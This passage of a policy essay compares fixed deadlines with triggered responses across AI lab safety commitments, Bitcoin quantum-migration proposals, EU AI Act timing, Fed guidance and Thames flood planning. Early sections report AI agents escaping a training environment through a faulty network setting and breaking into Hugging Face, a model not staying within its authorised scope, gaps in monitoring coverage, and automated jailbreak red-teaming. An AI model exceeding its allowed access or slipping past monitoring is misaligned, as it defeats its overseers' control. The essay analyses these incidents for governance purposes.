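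The pause of non-compliant Astra work is the only pause in the table that clearly followed a capability threshold set in advance. The largest pause seems to have been the one in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, cites TechCrunch in linking that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model that used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

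Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until the model met the company's safety standards. The pause applied a rule about what a model tends to do, not what it is able to do. Developers can write such rules in advance too, but under its framework OpenAI itself decides what each safeguard must achieve to pass.

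According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incident. InfoCom's article doesn't link the delay to a threshold either. Anthropic's policy allows voluntary pauses, so this delay may have been unrelated to a trigger.

OpenAI's framework addressed the kind of behaviour behind the break-in. A model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards against acting on its own before OpenAI could use it widely inside the company. This threshold had taken effect months before the break-in, but the protections that followed did not cover the test in which the break-in happened. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

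In *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), OpenAI has since cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. This resembles Anthropic's argument for withdrawing its promise, although OpenAI had just shown that a company could pause alone for at least a short time.

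### Were earlier thresholds passed without action?

Some critics think developers should have stopped long ago. They propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, or asking what triggers a careful person would have written several years ago and acting as if those triggers had been binding.

A commitment written in 2020, for example, might have called for a pause if a model showed apparent deception or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that at least resemble this. On this argument, developers should pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and those protections are in place, even if no model has fully met the condition, because the time to pause is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

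The argument is a useful check on shifting standards. People get used to each new ability, so behaviour that would have alarmed them in 2020 can seem ordinary by the time a model shows it. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 serves the same purpose.

But nobody made these commitments, and it is easy to choose a condition after a model has met it. People in 2020 might also have chosen badly. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently, and a year later it decided that the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 protections. A developer that had to act on every old guess could spend months on the wrong danger.

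The companies' actual commitments from 2023 are a fairer test of whether developers act on their thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections against biological weapons while they were still unsure whether a model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI did the same for cyber attacks. But the companies removed their thresholds for self-replication and persuasion, and Anthropic also removed one for automated research that it had added after 2023. The record therefore shows that developers dropped some thresholds before having to act on them, but not that they generally ignored them.

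The proposed remedy is also much stricter than an ordinary if-then commitment, in which the developer normally knows which protections would end the pause. The proposed pause would last until safety researchers agreed, which might never happen. A company that expected an indefinite pause would have even more reason not to report worrying behaviour.

OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a model's tendency to deceive its overseers or undermine safeguards as a subject for research. If the model is already rated High or Critical for something else, its safeguards must account for that tendency, but the framework does not require a pause for the tendency alone.

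An earlier trigger could have helped even without an indefinite pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they actually broke into Hugging Face. If earlier signs of misaligned behaviour had triggered a requirement to monitor every test this way, OpenAI would have had more than a day to stop the agents.

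## What happened where both designs were proposed for one problem?

In April 2026, Bitcoin users received two proposals, a day apart, for dealing with the quantum threat. Both aimed to stop anyone with a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) from stealing coins. One would restrict the old signatures on a schedule, and the other would do so only after somebody proved that a CRQC existed.

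Bitcoin has no bank that can reverse a theft. Anyone with the private key to an address can sign a payment from it, and a network of independently run computers, called nodes, checks the signature. These signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, so a CRQC could calculate the private key from the public one. Some addresses show their public key from the start, including the P2PK type common in Bitcoin's first years. Many others show only a fingerprint of the key until the owner first spends from them, so anyone who keeps using the same address after that leaves its key exposed.

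Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Could Survive Sale Of Satoshi's Coins, Expert Says* reports analyst James Check's estimate that about 6.9 million bitcoin have exposed keys. About 5 million are in reused addresses and 1.7 million are in P2PK addresses, whose owners have mostly been inactive for about 15 years. At the mid-April price of roughly $74,000, the exposed coins were worth about $510 billion.

### A freeze on a schedule

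The scheduled plan is BIP-361, a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (a numbered document that describes a possible change). The developer Jameson Lopp circulated an early version, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, in July 2025. The later version, *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), has two phases.

Phase A begins 160,000 blocks after the network activates the plan. Bitcoin adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, so this takes roughly three years. From then on, nodes reject any payment into a vulnerable address. Owners can still move coins out of a vulnerable address, but only to a post-quantum one. Phase B begins two years later. After that, an old signature is no longer enough to spend a coin.

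In the April version, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Faces Quantum Risk*, Phase B would have frozen any coins still at old addresses. A third phase would then have let some owners recover them. Live Bitcoin News reported that a reviewer known as Conduition had pointed out that the conditions for spending could be tightened instead, so that thieves failed but real owners could still spend their coins. By 14 June the proposal had changed in this direction. It no longer has a separate recovery phase, and Phase B requires a "rescue protocol" based on proof that only the real owner should be able to give.

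Such proof is possible because many wallets made since 2012 generate their keys from a single secret. A thief with a CRQC could calculate the key to one address but would be very unlikely to know the secret it came from. The owner could prove knowledge of that secret without revealing it. Building the rescue into Phase B also avoids a problem that Lopp noted in 2025. Recovering coins after a complete freeze would probably mean loosening Bitcoin's rules, which every node would have to upgrade to accept. Tightening the rules is easier because older nodes can keep operating.

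The rescue protocol still needs research, and Lopp and colleagues don't know how much of the bitcoin supply it could cover. They know of no way to make it work for P2PK coins, because a thief who calculated the key would know everything the owner does. For these coins they support a separate proposal, Hourglass, which limits how quickly anyone can spend them. Under the version Check examined, each block could include only one P2PK output (a sum left at an address by an earlier payment). At that rate, emptying all of the roughly 38,000 such outputs would take around 264 days. Hourglass would slow a theft without preventing it, and BIP-361 lists slowed theft among the options it criticises.

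BIP-361 contains no calendar date, although both sides describe it as a fixed timeline. Its five-year countdown starts only when the network activates the plan, which first requires a post-quantum signature method that Bitcoin users have not yet chosen. In the 2025 discussion, Lopp said he did not expect users to activate post-quantum cryptography until there was wide agreement that CRQCs were a real danger. If he is right, the countdown would start only after users had judged the threat to be real, so the plan would work partly like a trigger with a very long response time.

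That could make it too slow. The proposal cites estimates that a CRQC could arrive as early as 2027 to 2030. Even if the network had activated the plan in June 2026, Phase B would not have begun until mid-2031.

### A freeze on proof

BitMEX Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, published its alternative, "Avoiding An Unnecessary Quantum Freeze", on 15 April, according to its *Full List Of Research Articles*. The plan depends on a *canary fund*, a special address that would serve as an alarm.

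Normally, a user picks a private key and calculates the public key from it. For the canary address, BitMEX would instead derive the public key from a number whose origin anyone can check, to show that nobody had started with the private key. Spending from the address would then require calculating the private key from the public one. This avoids the disputes over demonstrations with small keys, because no ordinary computer could do that calculation for a full-size key. A mathematician who broke the system without a quantum computer would also set off the alarm, but Bitcoin would need protection then too.

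According to TFTC's *BitMEX's Quantum Canary* (2026), nodes would install the freeze rule in advance, and a payment from the canary address would immediately activate it for all vulnerable coins. Until then, the network would stay in what BitMEX calls a "canary watch state", and owners could still spend their coins.

Donations to the fund would serve as a bounty for whoever built the first CRQC. Each donor could set up their donation so that either their own key or the canary's could spend it. Donors could therefore withdraw at any time, which makes contributing less risky, but they might withdraw as soon as a CRQC seemed close, when the bounty would matter most.

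BitMEX also suggested a "safety window", which would temporarily lock coins that someone had just moved from a vulnerable address. HODL FM reports that the lock could last from one block to 50,000 blocks, or about a year. If somebody claimed the bounty during that time, the locked coins would freeze as well. For example, if a thief stole coins in January under a one-year lock and a rival laboratory claimed the bounty in June, the stolen coins would freeze and the thief would get nothing.

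The lock would affect honest people too. Someone who sold a car for bitcoin in March might not be able to spend the money until the following February. If the alarm went off in June, the seller could lose it, because nodes can't distinguish an honest payment from a theft. Without an exception, the same could happen to an owner who had just moved coins to a safe address.

The two Bitcoin plans would work out roughly as follows, assuming that users had adopted each one in time:

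| What happens | BIP-361 | Canary fund with a long lock |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a CRQC | Some owners who didn't move their coins lose them | Owners keep their coins, but payments from old addresses are slow |
| A company builds a CRQC and claims the bounty before Phase B | There is no bounty, so old coins stay exposed until Phase B unless users bring it forward | The freeze begins immediately |
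| A thief acts before Phase B | The thief can steal old coins | The theft succeeds unless someone else claims the bounty during the lock |
| A thief acts after Phase B | Most thefts fail, but P2PK thefts may only be slower | The theft succeeds unless someone else claims the bounty during the lock |

### The argument over confiscation

Many Bitcoin users objected to BIP-361 because it would take control of coins away from people who had done nothing wrong, possibly for no reason. Marty Bent, who founded the Bitcoin media company TFTC, called it "laughable". An executive at the company Metaplanet complained that the plan meant stealing people's money to stop others from stealing it, Bitcoinist reported. Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, wants optional post-quantum upgrades available now instead of a freeze scheduled in advance, according to Stacked Bitcoin.

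In 2025 the developer Antoine Riard warned that if users accepted one confiscation for an extraordinary reason, others could use it to justify more. He favoured voluntary upgrades and education, even if thieves emptied old addresses for a while. Lopp called this a fair fear but replied that it was also legitimate for a community to protect itself. He doesn't find his own plan attractive either. "I wrote it because I like the alternative even less," he said in April, in a post that HODL FM quotes.

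The disagreement is partly about how much damage a theft would do. BIP-361 warns of "significant economic disruption". Check thinks most exposed coins should not be counted, because exchanges and other active owners can move them once a safe address type exists. He compared a sale of all the P2PK coins with 60 to 90 days of selling in a rising market or late in a crash, and concluded that it would probably cause a long but not fatal fall in the price. If Check is right, the case for a scheduled freeze is weaker, because the freeze would prevent less harm. But he mainly measured whether buyers could absorb the coins, and a proven quantum theft could also frighten other holders into selling.

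Another developer, Tadge Dryja, raised a more practical objection to Lopp's 2025 version, which tied the introduction of post-quantum addresses to the end of the old signatures. Anyone who wanted to keep the old signatures would have had a reason to oppose the new addresses, so the deadline could have delayed the first step of the migration it was meant to speed up. Dryja said he generally preferred a freeze to a theft, and he hoped users would largely agree to freeze coins with exposed keys if someone proved that a CRQC had broken Bitcoin's signatures.

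BitMEX's canary fund is meant to provide that proof before most of the damage occurs. *Thoughts on a network policy for quantum-vulnerable UTXOs (long-exposure quantum attacks)* (2025), an earlier developer discussion, also considered a freeze after "Q-day", the day a practical quantum attack becomes public, but assumed that owners would have had enough warning to adopt new addresses first. The canary fund could give notice without a public theft if the first owner of a CRQC wanted the bounty.

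### Who would claim the bounty?

BitMEX hopes the first CRQC will belong to a regulated company such as Google or IBM, which would rather claim a legal bounty than commit an enormous theft. That preference seems plausible. According to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Could Avoid a Full Quantum Freeze Under New 'Canary' Proposal*, BitMEX concedes that the bounty may be too small to attract the first owner.

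Suppose the fund contains 1,000 bitcoin, worth about $74 million in mid-April. The P2PK coins alone were then worth about $127 billion, more than 1,700 times as much. A thief who expected to keep only 1% of them would still gain more than by claiming the bounty. To match that, donors would have to fund the bounty with more than 17,000 bitcoin, or about $1.3 billion. A thief could also steal the coins, wait for the lock to expire, and then claim the bounty.

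*If the Quantum Canary Sings, It's Too Late* describes a more patient attacker, who could use a CRQC to secretly calculate the keys to all the old P2PK coins and leave the coins where they were. If a rival seemed close to building a CRQC, the attacker could then move them all in about six blocks, or an hour. The essay therefore argues that the old coins are not a reliable alarm, as some Bitcoin users had hoped they would be if a thief took them first and gave everyone else time to react.

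The lock would help defend against such an attack, because the rival would have up to a year to claim the bounty and freeze the stolen coins. It would not help if the rival was further behind or preferred to stay quiet.

A government that secretly used a CRQC only to read other countries' messages would be less of a problem for Bitcoin than for encryption. Nobody would lose any coins, so no freeze would be necessary yet. The canary fund fails if someone uses a CRQC to steal coins and nobody claims the bounty in time.

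In the earlier model's terms, the canary fund cuts the response time for a freeze to almost zero. Its success then depends mostly on whether somebody gives the alarm. The lock makes this somewhat more likely by allowing a second laboratory to give it, but there is no good basis for estimating how likely it is. BIP-361 doesn't need anyone to give an alarm, but it leaves the coins exposed for about five years after activation.

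### How long would Bitcoin need?

A freeze stops thieves, but owners also need a safe address to move their coins to. BIP-360, a separate proposal that Lopp's 2025 version already relied on, describes a new address type, but Bitcoin users would still have to agree on a post-quantum signature. Developers would have to build the signature into the software, and wallets, exchanges and companies that store coins would then have to adopt it. Lopp and colleagues note that even ordinary changes to Bitcoin have often taken several years to win approval.

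Moving the coins should be the quickest part. In a separate essay, Lopp counted more than 16 million exposed public keys. If 35,000 outputs fit into six blocks, as the essay on the canary assumes, the network can move about 5,800 per block. With one output per key and no other traffic, it could move all 16 million in about 2,700 blocks, or 19 days. The coins are spread very unevenly among the keys. If a tenth of the keys held most of the value, their owners could move it in about two days.

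These figures are minimums, because reused addresses often hold many outputs and other people would still want to make payments. Bitcoinist reports that Check's figure of 264 days for emptying the P2PK addresses roughly matches an optimistic timetable for moving the whole network. Still, most of the value could probably move within days or weeks once a safe address type existed and the large exchanges were ready to use it.

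This narrows the dispute, because someone who wants to freeze coins only after proof can still want the new addresses as soon as possible, as Back does. If Bitcoin already had these addresses, most active owners could protect themselves without a freeze, which would matter mainly for lost coins and for owners who hadn't moved theirs. If the canary fund were triggered before Bitcoin had a safe address type, an immediate freeze would lock everyone's vulnerable coins until developers built one. Bitcoin would therefore need the upgrade before the trigger, even if it left the decision to freeze until then.

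The canary trigger also removes a reason to hurry. Lopp and colleagues argue that a known deadline gives every owner a private incentive to move, whereas an open-ended "some day" encourages delay. Owners who waited for the canary might be too late, because even moving coins to safety could then be dangerous. Ordinary payments reveal the public key for a few minutes before the network confirms them, and a fast enough quantum computer could use that time to redirect the money.

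Neither plan was close to taking effect in mid-2026. CryptoPotato reports that BIP-361 had entered the official repository of proposals, but this only means that anyone can refer to it by number. The June text is still marked as a draft and does not yet specify the signature proposal it requires. In April, Lopp called BIP-361 a rough contingency plan that needed more research and said it was not proposed for activation. BitMEX said the canary fund "may be worth consideration" and acknowledged that it would be more complicated than a simple freeze.

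### A trigger for Europe's AI rules

The European Union considered both designs for a different kind of problem, deciding when companies should have to start following its AI Act. The act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The duties of companies that develop these systems include managing risks, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The date was August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

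Companies were supposed to have technical standards explaining how to comply, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed starting the duties after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed. Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

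The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the condition and kept the two final dates. Their main reason was legal certainty, since companies would know when the duties began without waiting for a Commission decision. The National Law Review reported that the amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have started.

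Companies gained predictability, but the rules may start later than necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, if it had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the support was ready, the duties for hiring systems would have started on 1 July. Under the final law they start five months later, however early the standards appear. If the standards are late again, companies will be in the same position as in 2026, and legislators will probably face pressure to move the dates once more.

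The Commission's trigger depended on whether companies could comply, not on how dangerous their systems had become, so it was not a capability trigger. If hiring software had started to reject far more qualified people in early 2027, the duties would not have begun sooner. The delay could have protected companies from rules they didn't know how to follow, but it left job applicants without the protection of those rules.

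### What can two cases prove?

Bitcoin users object to a fixed date mainly because the protection itself could cost people their money. Companies covered by the AI Act, by contrast, could prepare for the rules but needed to know when to finish. Plausibly, people accept a fixed date more easily for work they can plan than for a measure that takes something away from them. Post-quantum migration involves both, since installing new software is work people can plan, while switching off equipment that cannot use it is closer to taking something away.

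The evidence for this is thin. European legislators could impose a decision, but Bitcoin's rules change only if enough users adopt new software, and users have so far chosen neither plan. The two triggers also measured different things. Nobody has yet claimed a canary bounty or had to meet the new European dates, so the cases show what people found acceptable in advance, not which design protects them better.

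## Can a date and a trigger be combined?

A single job can use both a date and a trigger. The date can govern the preparation while the trigger governs the action, or a warning can move an existing date. In the earlier model, using both for encryption cut the chance of harm from 40% to 32%, provided the two failed independently. Real combinations are harder to write because somebody has to decide what happens if the trigger fires before the preparation is finished.

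### Prepare by a date, act on a trigger

One way to combine a date and a trigger is for a developer to list the protections it would need at a capability threshold, estimate when a model might reach it, and set earlier dates for building those protections. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer switches the protections on, or delays the model if they aren't ready. This is Karnofsky's idea of planning backwards, but the developer also publishes the dates.

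Anthropic has followed part of this procedure since February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. The table compares the targets in the roadmap's May version with what the company had reported by 19 October.

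| Goal | Target | Reported by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Systematic checks on whether Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
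| Red teaming that beats the company's bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new goals added |

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic wanted an internal method that found more. It tested its automated system on the same eight weapons questions that bounty hunters had worked on, against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged this comparison itself and had not yet published the details.

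The secure research environment shows why some work needs a date. In May, Anthropic postponed the project so that the staff could work on its wider security improvements. The company also doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A company that waited for a trigger would have started measuring that slowdown only after a model had reached the threshold.

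Anthropic sets the goals, grades them and can withdraw them. Its policy calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic retired the goal about Claude's constitution, its description of how the model should behave, 18 days after the target date. It had done much of the work, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped a routine check of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These reasons are sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic retired a goal for good reasons or for convenience. A newer goal, on slowing the pace of AI development, is almost impossible to fail, because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal by 15 January 2027 or by explaining why it didn't.

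Anthropic is somewhat accountable for its roadmap. Its policy requires its risk reports to cover changes to the roadmap and any missed goals, and the company says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. Its full-time employees, board and trust see the complete roadmap, while the public sees a redacted version. Williams and Freund describe the goals as non-binding, and Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic keeps them outside the main policy because it updates them so often. Frequent updates are reasonable for a work plan, but they make it easier to lose track of what the company first promised.

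The larger problem is how the dates and the trigger are linked. Suppose a model reached the automated-research threshold in February 2027, before the monitoring was ready. Anthropic's policy would require the company to delay only in the two competitive situations described earlier. The company-wide security improvements aren't due until July 2027, five months later. A stricter combination would hold the model back until the developer had finished the work.

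### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI had already tried a self-imposed date with no trigger attached. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It said such AI could arrive before 2030 and that success was not guaranteed.

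In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. That month OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. The team had lasted ten months, and its target date was still more than three years away.

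Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised fifth of computing power.

The date may have helped attract researchers and money, but it gave the team no way to keep its resources when other projects competed for them. It was also so distant that OpenAI could end the programme without missing the deadline. A quarterly figure for the computing power the team received would have revealed any shortfall much sooner. Anthropic's roadmap is better in this respect because its goals are months apart and the company publishes a log of changes, but outsiders have no more power to enforce it than they had to enforce OpenAI's deadline.

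### Can a warning bring a date forward?

A government could also set a latest date and promise to bring it forward if a specified warning appeared. For example, it could require agencies to finish by the end of 2030, or within twelve months of NSA and NIST jointly concluding that a CRQC was likely within three years, whichever came first. The end of 2030 would be a *backstop date*, which applies even if no warning comes.

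None of the American or British post-quantum schedules described earlier seems to contain such a rule. The White House order sets fixed dates and has no provision for a CRQC looking closer than expected. The yearly report it requires from NSA's director covers progress on the migration, not the state of quantum computers. Under Vought's memorandum, OMB will issue further guidance "as needed", taking account of changing standards, risks and agencies' progress. OMB can therefore speed up the work, but it can also relax the schedule if agencies fall behind.

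The White House used the same kind of discretion when it moved the priority date to 2030. Of the cases so far, the European Commission's proposal for high-risk AI came closest to a written rule. It could have started companies' duties before the backstop dates, but legislators removed that part.

Discretion lets officials use secret intelligence and respond to evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of quantum computer that needs far fewer qubits. But somebody has to choose to make an unpopular announcement, usually against the advice of the agencies furthest behind. With a written rule, those agencies would know in advance how much time they would get and could plan for it.

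A written rule could still fail when officials have to apply it. An official who knows that agencies can't finish in twelve months has a reason to call the evidence inconclusive. NSA might also prefer to stay silent if it had learned of a foreign CRQC from a spy, because a sudden change of deadline could expose the source.

Bringing a deadline forward also doesn't speed up the migration. Suppose an agency has two years of migration left in January 2029 and a warning moves its deadline to the end of that year. It will miss the new date unless the rule also covers what to do with the unfinished systems. The agency might disconnect the least important ones and stop sending long-lived secrets over the rest. These measures can take effect within days, but they can't protect anything an adversary has already recorded.

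### What people heard from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explained the same decision first with a date and then with thresholds. Its aim was the opposite of a defender's, because it wanted to convince people that it would wait before acting, but the case still shows how people interpret dates and thresholds.

The Fed had kept its main interest rate near zero since December 2008. It could hardly cut the rate further, but it could encourage borrowing by persuading people that the rate would stay low. On 9 August 2011 its policy committee said that economic conditions would probably justify keeping the rate very low "at least through mid-2013". In January 2012 it changed the date to late 2014, and in September to mid-2015.

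A date was easy to understand, but people could take it as a promise when the committee meant a forecast that depended on the economy. The later dates could be good news, if they meant the Fed would support the recovery for longer, or bad news, if they meant it now expected a weaker recovery. The economist Jeffrey Campbell and his colleagues called such a promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, and such a forecast "Delphic", after the oracle. In September 2012 the committee tried to resolve the ambiguity by adding that it expected to keep its support in place for a considerable time after the recovery strengthened.

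That December it replaced the date with thresholds. It would keep the rate near zero at least as long as three conditions held:

- Unemployment was above 6.5%. It was then just under 8%.
- The committee expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no more than 2.5%.
- People's long-term expectations of inflation remained stable.

If employment recovered quickly, anyone could now expect an earlier rise in interest rates without waiting for the Fed to announce a new date.

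The new form led to a different misunderstanding, that the Fed would raise rates when unemployment reached 6.5%. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, stressed that the numbers were thresholds, not triggers, so reaching one would only allow the committee to consider a rise. Unemployment then fell faster than the committee had expected, partly because some people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. In December 2013 the committee said it would probably keep the rate near zero well after unemployment passed 6.5%. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the number. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month, but the Fed didn't raise rates until December 2015, 20 months later.

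The US post-quantum dates are ambiguous in the same way as the Fed's. When the White House moved the priority date to 2030, agencies couldn't tell whether officials expected a CRQC sooner or just wanted the work done faster. An agency that believes the second explanation may feel safer missing the date.

Readers may understand a threshold differently from the people who wrote it. The Fed promised not to act before a certain point, whereas a safety threshold should make somebody act by a certain point. An AI developer that only promises to "consider" protections at a threshold has made a promise closer to the Fed's, even if the public thinks it promised more.

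The Fed also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because a separate agency measured unemployment and published the figure every month. The committee couldn't change it to suit its decision. People still misread the figure when it fell for the wrong reason, which is a danger for any rule based on a single measure.

### Resetting the date at regular reviews

Officials expected from the beginning to revise the plan for London's flood defences. The Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river near Woolwich, protects the city when a high tide and a storm push water up from the North Sea. Engineers designed it to last until 2030. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the government can't be sure when London will need a replacement.

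The first Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the environment ministry approved in 2012, started from an estimate of 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a review of the plan, officials could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. They also chose ten indicators to watch. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains the procedure:

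1. Every five years, staff check indicators such as the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes at risk. They also look at new projections of sea-level rise.
2. Every ten years, the agency updates the plan and changes its dates if the evidence calls for it.
3. The agency decides on the barrier's future well before London needs the replacement, to leave time for planning and construction.

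The 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades and that defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that in 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, because it had concluded that planning and approval needed longer. The date by which the replacement has to work stayed at 2070, so the time between decision and operation grew from 20 years to 30. A better estimate of the response time was therefore enough to change the decision date.

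The agency has also kept all its design options open, because its review found that their costs and benefits had become much closer. The options range from upgrading the present barrier to building a new one further downstream, and the agency will reassess them by 2030. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates eventually, but couldn't justify the extra cost on current projections.

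This flexibility has limits. Greenwich Wire (2026) reported in August, citing the Financial Times, that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. In the same newspaper report, the IET, an engineering institution, put the cost at £20 billion or more.

If the work takes the 30 years that the 2023 plan allows, a replacement needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020. Even if the work takes only the 20 years in the original plan, a decision in 2040 would not produce a replacement until 2060. The agency may be able to build faster in an emergency, but the reported change would use up most or all of the margin it had added three years earlier.

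The closures also show how hard an indicator can be to interpret. Carbon Brief counted four in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 between 2000 and the winter of 2013–14. By 18 February that winter, the year's total had reached 43, close to the limit of 50 a year in the agency's guidance. But 38 of those closures were to relieve river flooding, and only five were to keep out the tide. The rise that year was poor evidence of a higher sea, though every closure still wears the gates.

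The agency both operates the barrier and monitors its use, so it could lower the count by closing the gates less often for river floods. That might be a good way to make the barrier last longer if other defences are adequate, but it could also make the indicator look better while putting homes upstream at greater risk. Ministers can easily use the reviews to postpone a £20 billion decision, because they can always wait for more evidence from the next one.

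Regular reviews work best when the threat changes little between them. The sea rises slowly enough for a check every five years to be useful. If the AI time horizons described earlier kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times between two such checks. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which is a more suitable interval, but frequent reviews leave less time for testing. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had improved them.

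A post-quantum schedule could use the Thames procedure with a shorter interval. Once a year, officials would publish their estimates of the machine an attack needs, the best machine known to exist and the work remaining in each agency. They would then have to change the deadline or explain why it still made sense. Their explanation would also help prevent the kind of confusion that the Fed's changing dates caused.

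### Making a late trigger safe

A defender who can respond faster can wait longer for a warning. For encryption, Vought requires cryptographic agility, which is meant to speed up the response by making methods easy to swap.

Suppose an agency's payroll program has RSA written into its code. To replace RSA, programmers have to rewrite the program, test it and install the new version everywhere. Vought's memorandum describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the program leaves encryption to a separate library and a configuration file sets the method the library uses. An administrator can then change the method by editing the file. The computer at the other end also has to support the new method, so the two computers select a method they share when they connect. The systems that create and store keys also need to handle the new kind of key.

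With this arrangement, a change that used to take five years might take three months, so an 18-month warning that would have been useless before would be long enough. Similarly, OpenAI reused Astra's safeguards for GPT-6.1 Terra, so most of the protection already existed when the new model needed it.

Agencies still have to build the flexibility beforehand, and Vought set dates for that. They should make all their systems agile during the 2028–2030 phase. They must also support TLS 1.3, a version of the web-security protocol that makes it easier to add post-quantum methods, by 2 January 2030. In practice, a late trigger for encryption depends on an earlier date for the preparation.

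Agility also doesn't make people more likely to notice a warning. In the earlier encryption example, even if every agency could switch instantly, the chance of harm would still be 45%, compared with 40% under the calendar mandate. The 45% is the 90% chance that a CRQC ever arrives multiplied by the 50% chance that nobody notices the warning.

Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Some devices have their signature-checking method fixed at the factory, and others lack the memory for a new one. A 2,048-bit RSA signature takes up 256 bytes, whereas signatures under NIST's lattice-free standard take up tens of kilobytes, according to the memorandum. A small sensor can't be reconfigured to hold them. Vought tells agencies to identify systems that can't support the new methods and prioritize them for replacement or retirement, so the response time for this equipment is still the time it takes to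 buy and install a replacement.

Agility helps even less with stored secrets. If a file must stay secret for ten years, the agency still needs ten years' warning, however quickly it can change its encryption. A late trigger is therefore more reasonable for signatures on modern equipment than for confidential data.

The flexibility can also create a weakness. If two devices still support an old method, an attacker may tamper with their opening messages to trick them into using it. This is called a downgrade attack. Vought therefore wants administrators to be able to restrict devices to acceptable methods. Somebody eventually has to remove the old method, and a date is useful for that too.

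Agencies and their suppliers mostly judge for themselves whether a system is agile, and they can judge it agile even if it has never changed its encryption. A better test would be a drill in which an agency switches a working system to another approved method and records how long it takes. The agency would then have a measured response time instead of a guess, and it would find out which devices can't switch, while there is still time to replace them.
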